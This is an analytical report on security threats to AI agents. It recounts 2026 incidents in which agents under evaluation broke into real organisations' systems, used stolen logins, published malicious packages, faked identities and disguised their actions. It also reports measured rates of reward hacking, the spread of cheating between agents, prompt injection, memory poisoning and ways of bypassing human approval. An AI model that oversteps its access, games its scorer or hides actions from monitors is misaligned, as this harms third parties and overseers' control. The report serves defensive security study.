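A company that uses a fixed set of tools can prevent most of the harm with old methods. Someone can read each tool's description before approving the tool, and software can reject the tool if the description later changes. Least privilege would keep the currency converter away from passwords, though the company must also stop other tools from fetching passwords for it. For such companies, poisoned descriptions are an amplified form of the Trojan horse.

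Poisoned tool descriptions are a new threat to agents that find and connect to unfamiliar tools while they work, as some users want them to. Such an agent has to read a stranger's description to decide whether a tool is useful, and the description is supposed to influence what the agent does next. A signature doesn't help if the author is the attacker, and requiring a person to approve every tool would prevent the agent from finding tools unattended.

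## Agents that cause harm without an attacker

Most of the threats to agents described so far begin with someone planting a malicious instruction or program. In 2026, agents broke into several outside organisations' computers while trying to complete a task set by testers, although no one had planted anything malicious. NIST already lists harm from uncompromised models as a separate category, but a security officer in 1980 would have had to fit these cases into older categories.

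### Accidents, Trojan horses and insiders

Ware's category of accidental disclosure covered harm that faults and mistakes caused without an attacker. A Trojan horse has an attacker, its author, though the person running it is innocent.

Insiders already have access to the system. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), Anderson divided them into three classes:

- A *masquerader* uses somebody else's account.
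- A *legitimate user* misuses access that the organisation has granted, like a payroll clerk who looks up a neighbour's salary.
- A *clandestine user* has enough control over the system to avoid or alter its records.

Access checks do little against any of them, since the masquerader has a valid password and the clerk has permission. Anderson therefore turned to the audit trail, the computer's record of who did what. Many installations already kept these records mainly for billing, and security staff received more printouts than they could read. Anderson proposed software that would work out each user's normal hours, files and volume of activity, then flag sessions that differed sharply.

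A masquerader who copies 500 files at 3 a.m. stands out if the account's owner usually opens ten a day, but a clerk who looks up one extra salary doesn't. A clandestine user may leave no record.

Dorothy Denning developed the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The software keeps a profile of normal activity and raises an alarm when a new record departs from it. Denning assumed that people who break into a system use it abnormally. Security teams still depend on this general kind of monitoring, and it raised alarms in two of the 2026 cases.

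### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents got out through a shared package service, began with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

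The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so the details of the incident are less certain than its scale.

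OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

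Some agents did question in their reasoning whether they had permission. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" about the attack on Hugging Face, then treated the goal as a reason to continue. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used other people's exposed login details, ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, as Willison recounts. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

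OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. Intrusion detection is hard in this case because a test of hacking skill produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

### Tests with an open connection

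OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a fictional network to find hidden data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company.

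The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model's reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was a simulation.
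- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company was real, it stopped.

Two of the organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The company initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour and named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

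Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. A model had attacked an unnamed company during a cybersecurity test after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to Shepparton News, Irregular said that this was the same problem Anthropic had reported and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

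The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

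In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

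Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so the rate was about one in five, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The two figures measure different things, because AISI also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's review also covered any run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

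### What the organisations changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI drew similar conclusions about what had gone wrong.

| Weakness | Changes |
|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet, directly or through another service | OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections and adding a second, independent layer of isolation. Anthropic asks testers to verify the sandbox before every test. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access |
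| Some tasks had no legitimate solution, or seemed to have none | Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable, and AISI is adding similar checks |
| Instructions did not set clear limits | Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" and not merely that there is no access |
| Nobody was watching closely enough as the runs happened | All three are adding monitors that can alert staff or stop a run |

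Meta told the BBC it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

Lampson or Ware would have recognised closing off connections as a control, but checking that a task is possible is less familiar as a security measure. An ordinary program that cannot find a file reports an error and stops, so its operator has no security reason to worry about impossible requests. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

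The new monitors also read the agent's written reasoning. Anderson's audit trails had no equivalent, because a payroll clerk leaves no record of why they opened a file. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But written reasoning is useful evidence only while models write it openly. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise models for the content of their reasoning, because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is doing, but it found that some of its training runs had done this accidentally.

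### How often agents cheat

The incidents were extreme examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a good score without doing the task as intended. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this in ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

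The scenarios covered 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating could mean tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be due to chance, but smaller differences may not be. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 percent, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The rates also depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat at a particular company.

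An agent's resistance to attackers seems to be separate from its tendency to cheat. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. A company that chose an agent only for its resistance to prompt injection could end up with one that cheats more often.

Cheating can also spread without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent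 of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

These were experiments in which a cheat was available and the agents knew what would pass. Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users, of which 17.2 percent involved destructive actions and 6.6 percent unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They suggest that the behaviour also occurs outside tests, but they cannot show how common it is.

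### Where the old categories fit

In the Anthropic and Meta cases, somebody left a connection open by mistake, and private data ended up exposed. "Accidental disclosure" describes that human error well, just as it describes a failed circuit that gives one user another's data. It does not describe what the agents did next, which included scanning 9,000 computers for a way in.

In 1972, Anderson's panel distinguished between a faulty program and a hostile programmer. An agent stuck on a task can search for a way around controls as persistently as a hostile programmer, even though nobody wants to cause harm. Controls that are good enough for accidents may therefore be too weak for agents.

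The agent resembles a Trojan horse in that its operators run it willingly and give it access, and it then does something they did not want. But a Trojan horse has an author who hid the harmful function, so a buyer can reduce the risk by choosing an honest supplier. That defense would not have helped OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied their own agents and had planted nothing in them. Lampson's confinement rules are more useful here because they limit what a program can reach, regardless of why it misbehaves.

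The insider classes match the agents' actions most closely. Agents that used other people's login details at Hugging Face were masqueraders. AISI's agents resembled the legitimate user, because they misused their authorized internet access. Some of OpenAI's agents acted like clandestine users. METR found that agents disguised some of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs used by its graders and monitors.

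The comparison breaks down over motive. A dishonest employee usually wants money, revenge or an advantage, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution may be enough to stop them, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. The prospect of a check by the scorer led OpenAI's agents to try to hide their cheating rather than stop.

Developers can also influence an agent through the software it runs in and its standing instructions. OpenAI found that using the software and instructions from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. But a 100-fold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did.

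### Too much access, or a new kind of component

One reading of the 2026 cases is that organisations gave software too much access, a problem covered by the principle of least privilege. A conventional security scanner given the wrong list of addresses would also probe strangers' computers, and its owner would blame the list. Anthropic's models gained access with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and a closed connection would have prevented all three incidents. OpenAI points out that AISI's instructions did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet.

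But a scanner works through its list and stops. When Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, it tried one method after another, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. AISI's agent invented people to answer a maintainer's doubts. Nobody had programmed these steps, so nobody could have removed them in advance. OpenAI had also tried to close its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that were unknown at the time. An operator who sets permissions has to guess what a component will attempt, which is much harder when the component keeps looking for alternatives.

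Training can make such behaviour more likely. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This shows that the tendency can come from what a model has learned to do for a reward, without a programmer's error or an attacker's instruction. It does not prove that cheating during training caused the July incidents, and Anthropic says it was not the only cause.

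Both readings are partly right, and which one applies depends on the agent's job. An agent taking a hacking test usually needs no contact with the outside world, so isolating it still works and doesn't spoil the test. For such jobs the threat is amplified, because the isolation has to withstand a determined search from inside.

The problem is new where the job and the harm require the same permission. Suppose a company uses an agent to get its bug fixes accepted by public software projects. The agent has to write to maintainers, and the permission that lets it send an honest request also lets it send a false one. CaMeL and FIDES would be of limited help, because they keep strangers' text from influencing the plan, and here the planning model itself may produce the bad plan. A person could read every message before it goes out, but then the agent would no longer work unattended.

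## Threat lists for agents and how they have fared

Security teams use threat lists to decide what to test, who should handle a problem and what to count as an incident. The 2026 break-ins are hard to place on many of these lists, which start from either an attacker or a programming error. Older lists also had to cover unfamiliar technology, and how well they did so depended largely on what they sorted threats by.

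### Five lists from the network era

In 1994 Carl Landwehr and three colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory sorted 50 documented flaws by how each had entered the system, when, and in which part. For example, among the weaknesses the Morris worm used, the mail program's testing feature was deliberate but not malicious, while the buffer overflow in the status service was an accident. Both entered during development, in supporting software outside the core of the operating system.

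The scheme also worked for the web, where cross-site scripting is usually an accidental flaw introduced during development. It suits prompt injection less well. Landwehr's team had no reason to include a language model among the possible locations of a flaw, and prompt injection doesn't result from a particular programming mistake that someone could correct.

John Howard's 1997 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon classified attacks instead of flaws. It covered 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995 to CERT, a response centre founded after the Morris worm. Howard described each attack as a chain in which an attacker uses a tool to gain access, obtains a result and so achieves an objective. From these reports, Howard estimated that a typical computer on the Internet was involved in an incident about once every 45 years and that, apart from denial-of-service attacks, incidents were generally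 growing more slowly than the Internet.

Howard's chain still describes most attacks, but its list of tools is out of date. For example, it uses "autonomous agent" to mean a program such as a worm or virus. The chain also has to begin with an attacker who has an objective, so what happened at Hugging Face does not fit it well.

The CVE catalogue had the more modest aim of giving each publicly known flaw a single identifier. In the 1990s, makers of security tools used different names for the same flaw, so their customers could not easily tell whether two products had found one problem or two. MITRE began numbering flaws in 1999, starting with 321 entries. The numbers don't describe causes or effects, so MITRE has rarely had to rethink them because of new technology.

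Recording a flaw as a CVE assumes that it belongs to a particular product and that somebody can fix it. Coding errors in MCP servers fit this description, but a model's general tendency to follow planted text does not, because developers cannot easily confirm that retraining has removed a weakness, as Hayum and colleagues point out.

Also in 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft proposed STRIDE, which sorts threats by their effect. The initials stand for spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Developers go through a diagram of their system and consider which of the six could happen at each point. People want protection from these effects on any shared system, so the same list has served for desktop programs, websites and cloud services. However, a stolen tape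 and a poisoned email need different controls, even though both can lead to information disclosure.

MITRE's ATT&CK, published in 2015, records what real intruders do, step by step, and groups their techniques by purpose, such as stealing passwords or getting data out. MITRE started with Windows networks and later added phones, cloud services and industrial equipment. It had to keep adding techniques, but the purposes changed much less because intruders want similar things from most machines. Using other people's login details, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, is a standard ATT&CK technique, but MITRE assumes that whoever does this is an adversary.

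Threat categories based on effect or purpose have therefore lasted better than those based on location or tool. They are less useful for choosing a control, which usually depends on how the threat works.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP is a nonprofit organisation known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, which it first published in 2003. In December 2025 it released a similar list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which named incidents for six of the ten entries.

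| Entry | What goes wrong | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended role | None |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads as it runs | GitHub MCP exploit |
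| 5. Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects the agent long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
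| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or acts on its own | Replit |

The list sorts threats in several ways at once. Goal hijack is something an attacker does, cascading failure is an effect, and the supply chain is a route into the system. One incident can therefore belong under several entries, and two of OWASP's own examples might fit better elsewhere. In the GitHub example, the MCP server was genuine and the attack came from a public issue that the agent read, which makes it goal hijack. In the Amazon Q example, someone slipped an instruction to delete files into the official release of Amazon's coding assistant. OWASP lists this under tool misuse, although it is clearly a supply chain attack.

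OWASP has revised its web Top 10 repeatedly. For example, it dropped cross-site request forgery in 2017, when many programming frameworks included a defence, and merged cross-site scripting into a broader injection category in 2021. Such changes may not matter much for a list meant to draw attention to urgent problems, but they make a Top 10 unsuitable for comparing incidents over several decades.

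### Other lists for agents

MITRE's ATLAS applies the approach of ATT&CK to AI. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces ATLAS to a table of attacks that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, before agents were in common use. MITRE has since added techniques such as memory poisoning, as Microsoft notes in an article on that attack.

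NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy last updated in 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. It covers models in general, including image classifiers and agents.

In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Koch's *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) adds a sixth group for the supply chain, which the agencies cover within other groups.

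| List | Main basis for sorting | Place for harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | A mixture of attacks, routes and effects | Rogue agents, and some cascading failures |
| ATLAS | The purpose of each step in an attack | None |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | The attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and the stage of the model's life | None |
| Joint government guidance | The aspect of the system that creates the risk | Mainly behaviour |

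The joint guidance gives an organisation a practical starting point, because the organisation already has someone managing permissions and someone else managing system design. Some of the guidance's examples could come from the 1970s. In one, a customer-support agent gets its permissions at start-up and nobody checks them again, so an attacker who takes over one component can keep using an old approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation was meant to prevent this.

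But the groups can separate cases that have the same mechanism. In the example for behaviour risks, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the employee does not. This is a confused deputy, which the guidance discusses under privilege. The behaviour group also includes an agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarting a server. That case involves no attacker, and the two cases need different controls.

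Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the same people worked on them. Two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, served on OWASP's review board. So did Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the lead author of its attack taxonomy. Microsoft's list also cites OWASP's earlier work.

### Attempts to measure what the lists miss

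*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to teams of agents. OWASP's work on agents ranked first, with 65.3 percent coverage. That percentage appears to be the average score divided by the maximum, on a scale from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33 percent, and OWASP's average was slightly below the middle of the scale.

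The 193 threats are also a questionable standard. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model generate about 1,700 candidates and told it to explain how each differed from known risks, and an expert then reviewed the results. This method favours threats that sound new. For example, one threat that passed the review is submitting a risky request on a Friday so that it is automatically approved before anyone returns on Monday. That would work in any office with such a rule, whether or not it used AI agents.

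Chu objects to sorting by type of attack because it does not show a designer where to put a control. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent system involved and by how long the attack takes to act. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which ran to April 2026, tested attacks that persist from one session to another or lie dormant until something triggers them. A list organised only by attack type would not reveal that gap. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts for each category are uncertain.

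*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) is closer to Howard's approach, because it starts from 695 documented incidents with agents in use. It sorts them into 12 kinds of failure across three stages of a user's dealings with an agent. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy it compared, although giving an agent less autonomy changed how far a failure spread and whether the user could undo it.

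### Microsoft's forecast and a year of testing

Microsoft's taxonomy is one of the few threat lists that can be compared with later evidence. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. It lists 27 kinds of failure, 10 described as novel and 17 as existing but more serious in agents. They drew on interviews, design reviews and some testing, and tried to cover future systems as well as current ones. Microsoft's AI Red Team then tested agents for a year and released a second version in June 2026.

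By "novel", Bryan and colleagues meant that nobody had seen the failure in generative AI systems that were not agents. They were therefore comparing agents with chatbots, and several of their novel failures are older than chatbots:

- An attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one, and the system sends work to the impostor. This is ordinary impersonation, and authentication prevents it.
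- An attacker adds ten agents that all vote the same way to a system that decides by consensus. John Douceur, also at Microsoft, described this kind of attack on computer networks in 2002.
- Planted text makes an agent end its output with "STOP", which the surrounding software treats as a command to end the run. Telephone callers exploited a similar weakness in the 1960s by whistling the tone that exchanges used to control calls.

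*AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press article on the first version, emphasised the novel failures. But three of the existing failures were especially prominent in the tests that followed.

Bryan and colleagues had expected that indirect prompt injection could be the most significant failure, and Microsoft found that it remained the most reliable way to gain a foothold. Bryan and colleagues had also warned that an attacker could send users so many approval requests that they stopped reading them. Testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness, partly through this kind of fatigue. They also split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review.

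The third successful forecast was memory poisoning, which the red team often achieved in combination with prompt injection. Bryan and colleagues had already demonstrated it on an email assistant. They sent the assistant a message telling it to forward all future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. It forwarded 4 of 10 relevant emails, and in the other cases it had usually not checked its memory. When the researchers told it to check its memory before every reply, which also made it more dependable as an assistant, the attack's success rate rose above 80 percent.

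There is less evidence on the novel failures. Microsoft added a category for agents that falsely claim authority, which supports the earlier concern about impersonation. But its article on the second version reports no test results for tampering with the way a system creates new agents, or for attacks that several agents assemble piece by piece. The article states that testing disproved some forecasts but doesn't identify which ones, and it describes frequencies with words such as "high" instead of counts. The same team wrote the forecasts and did the testing.

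The second version added seven categories. The table sorts them by whether old controls would be enough.

| New category | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tool or template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Amplified for a fixed set of reviewed tools, new if the agent finds tools unattended |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent | Amplified if the plan can be fixed beforehand, new if strangers' text has to shape it |
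| Trust escalation between agents | A misled agent claims authority it does not have | Amplified |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Tiny text, off-screen buttons or images carry instructions | Amplified if rules can limit the resulting web requests, new for open-ended browsing |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session influences later steps | Amplified if the work can be split into separate sessions, new if later steps need the earlier material |
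| MCP and plugin abuse | A server misleads the agent or overrides instructions from other servers | Carried over for coding errors, otherwise the same as for supply chain compromise |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Carried over |

Microsoft found that capability disclosure enabled many of the most damaging attacks, and testers often got the details just by asking. The verdict on this category may therefore seem the most surprising. But under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, if an approval rule fails once an attacker knows it, the rule needs fixing even if the agent keeps it secret. Bryan and colleagues probably missed this category because they left out failures that agents inherit from chatbots, unless agents added something to them. Revealing a chatbot's instructions is mostly an embarrassment.

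Microsoft calls supply chain compromise novel because the attacker supplies instructions in ordinary language rather than malicious code. The difference is real, but a company can still review a tool's description before approving the tool.

Visual attacks are harder to control than most of the others. In a related trick called clickjacking, a page hides a button under something harmless so that a person clicks it by mistake. Browsers let a site refuse to appear inside another site's page, which prevents the usual version. This defense does not help when an agent reads an instruction in an image, so the best available control is to check the web requests that result from the agent's clicks.

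Five of the seven categories are partly new, all because the agent has to use a stranger's words to decide what to do. Those words may arrive in a tool's description, a picture or an earlier part of the session. Microsoft has good reason to keep the categories separate, because testers need to try every route. But a company that counted them as five new threats would overestimate how many different problems researchers have to solve.

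### One poisoned document, three lists

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the documents in a project folder. One of them, written by a supplier, contains a hidden instruction to email a confidential contract to an outside address. The agent has permission to read the folder and send email, so it sends the contract.

| List | Best match | Other plausible matches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, version 1 | Indirect prompt injection, an existing failure | Excessive permissions |
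| OWASP Top 10 | Agent goal hijack | Tool misuse |
| Joint government guidance | Behaviour, under malicious exploitation | Privilege, as a confused deputy |

The case is easy to place in Microsoft's list, because Bryan and colleagues give almost the same example. It could fit two of OWASP's categories. Goal hijack covers hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data. But according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse includes cases where poisoned input leads an agent to misuse a legitimate tool, as this agent did with its email tool. The joint guidance mentions prompt injection in its behaviour category, but its privilege category covers attackers who exploit an agent's greater access.

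The choice of category affects who has to prevent a repeat. If the company files the incident under behaviour, it may ask its AI supplier for a more resistant model, whereas under privilege, its own staff may remove the agent's access to email. Removing access is more dependable here, because the agent doesn't need to send email to summarise a folder.

The lists also differ on whether the incident is new. The first version of Microsoft's list classifies it as existing because chatbots are also vulnerable to prompt injection. NIST includes indirect prompt injection among the novel risks of agents because it compares agents with ordinary software. Neither comparison shows whether an old control would have worked. An old control would have worked in this case, so the threat is amplified. It would have been new if the employee had asked the agent to do whatever the suppliers' documents requested,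 including sending files to the suppliers.

ATLAS lets an investigator record the planted instruction, the use of the email tool and the removal of the contract as separate steps instead of choosing one label for the whole incident. This takes more work, but it shows several places where a control could have stopped the attack. It also lets someone reclassify the incident when the lists change.

### What people told NIST

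In its January 2026 request for public advice on securing agents, NIST named three kinds of risk specific to machine learning:

- Attackers may supply harmful data, either while a model is being trained or while it is working. The second case includes indirect prompt injection.
- Someone may deliberately plant a backdoor in a model.
- A model that nobody has tampered with may still do harm, for instance by meeting its stated goal in a way its developers did not want.

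A backdoor in a model is the same kind of threat as Thompson's trap door, hidden in a component whose contents nobody can read. Isolating the agent still limits what the backdoor can do, so the backdoor is an amplified threat where the agent's job needs little access. The 2026 break-ins illustrated the risk of harm from a model that nobody has tampered with.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel threats, and that security concerns are holding back their adoption. They also widely agreed that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

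NIST probably encouraged both answers by asking first about threats "unique" to agents and later about which existing guidelines were most relevant. The responses are more informative about where people thought the existing rules fell short. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 of them in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. The most common request was for NIST to extend its current frameworks rather than create a separate one for agents. Many commenters considered prompt injection the leading threat and wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Anthropic and Microsoft said that federal definitions of a security incident did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

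Many of the commenters also sell security products. Companies that manage digital identities, for instance, wanted agents to have verifiable identities, and some proposed their own systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chose could become the default for everyone else. The consultation is therefore better evidence of what the industry wants than of how common each threat is.

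### The case that nothing is new

In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to saying that agents need no separate kind of security. They describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that face many of the same threats as other software, and recommend managing them within existing security frameworks. Koch similarly argues that agents can increase the danger from criminals without any new kind of attack, by making familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

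Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that existing frameworks assume predictable programs, clear trust boundaries, hostile inputs that defenders can recognise, and systems that keep nothing from one task to the next. None of these assumptions holds for teams of agents, but some had failed long before. Time-sharing systems began keeping data between jobs, and networks blurred trust boundaries.

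Hayum and colleagues accept that many of the underlying questions "are not new" but identify four ways agents differ from traditional software. Developers cannot fully specify what an agent will do, trace a failure to particular lines of code, easily tell a compromised agent from a healthy one, or confirm that a repair has worked.

They overstate the first difference when they write that developers can test traditional software exhaustively. Ware's task force considered this impossible for operating systems in 1970. But programmers have at least proved that the small kernel seL4 meets its specification, and nobody can yet prove the same for a language model. The difficulty of confirming a repair is also a strong argument, because much ordinary security work is fixing a known flaw and checking that the fix is in place.

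The guidance is strong evidence that familiar controls are not enough for some jobs. The agencies recommend established frameworks, but they also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They do not give this advice about IT systems in general, which banks and hospitals rely on for their most sensitive work.

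## Why known defences came into use late

Governments now advise companies to protect agents with established controls, but companies may take a long time to follow that advice. In the network era, organisations often adopted a defence decades after somebody had described the threat. A workable defence usually existed already, so the delay came more from how people tested, bought and paid for security than from a lack of ideas.

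### Four delays

The table follows four threats from an early description to a notable attack, and then to the year when a control became common. Anderson's 1972 study, Spafford's account of the Morris worm and Cheswick's 1990 paper supply three of the dates. The others come from these sources:

- Microsoft added support for non-executable memory to Windows XP in an August 2004 update.
- Bellovin's 1989 paper credits the attack on trusted addresses to Robert Morris, who described it in 1985, three years before releasing the worm. Tsutomu Shimomura, whose computers Kevin Mitnick attacked, dated that attack to Christmas Day 1994. Bellovin reported in 2004 that cryptographic alternatives were available for the main internet services.
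- The hacker magazine *Phrack* described SQL injection in December 1998. A US indictment from 2009 dates an attack on the payment company Heartland to December 2007. David C puts the peak of such attacks at around 2010.
- Google announced in January 2010 that it had detected intruders in its corporate network the previous month. In January 2022 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to adopt zero trust.

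| Threat | Described | Notable attack | Control common | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1972 | 1988, Morris worm | 2004, non-executable memory | 32 years |
| Trust in network addresses | 1985 | 1994, Mitnick | By 2004, cryptographic authentication | Up to 19 years |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2007, Heartland | After about 2010, safer default settings | At least 12 years |
| Perimeter-only defence | 1990 | 2009, Google | 2022, zero trust in US agencies | About 32 years |

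These four cases are famous partly because the delays did so much damage, so the usual delay is probably shorter. For clickjacking, the delay was much shorter. Researchers named it in 2008, and Microsoft's browser offered websites a defence in 2009.

The dates also depend on judgement. Anderson's panel described an attack that needed an account on the machine. Counting from the Morris worm instead would halve the delay for buffer overflows. An order to adopt zero trust does not show that agencies had done so. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, assign perimeter defence to the 1990s and early 2000s but acknowledge that old and new approaches often coexist.

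The table does not show when each control first became available. Execute permissions and query parameters were both available early, so the long delay was in adopting controls that engineers already knew how to build.

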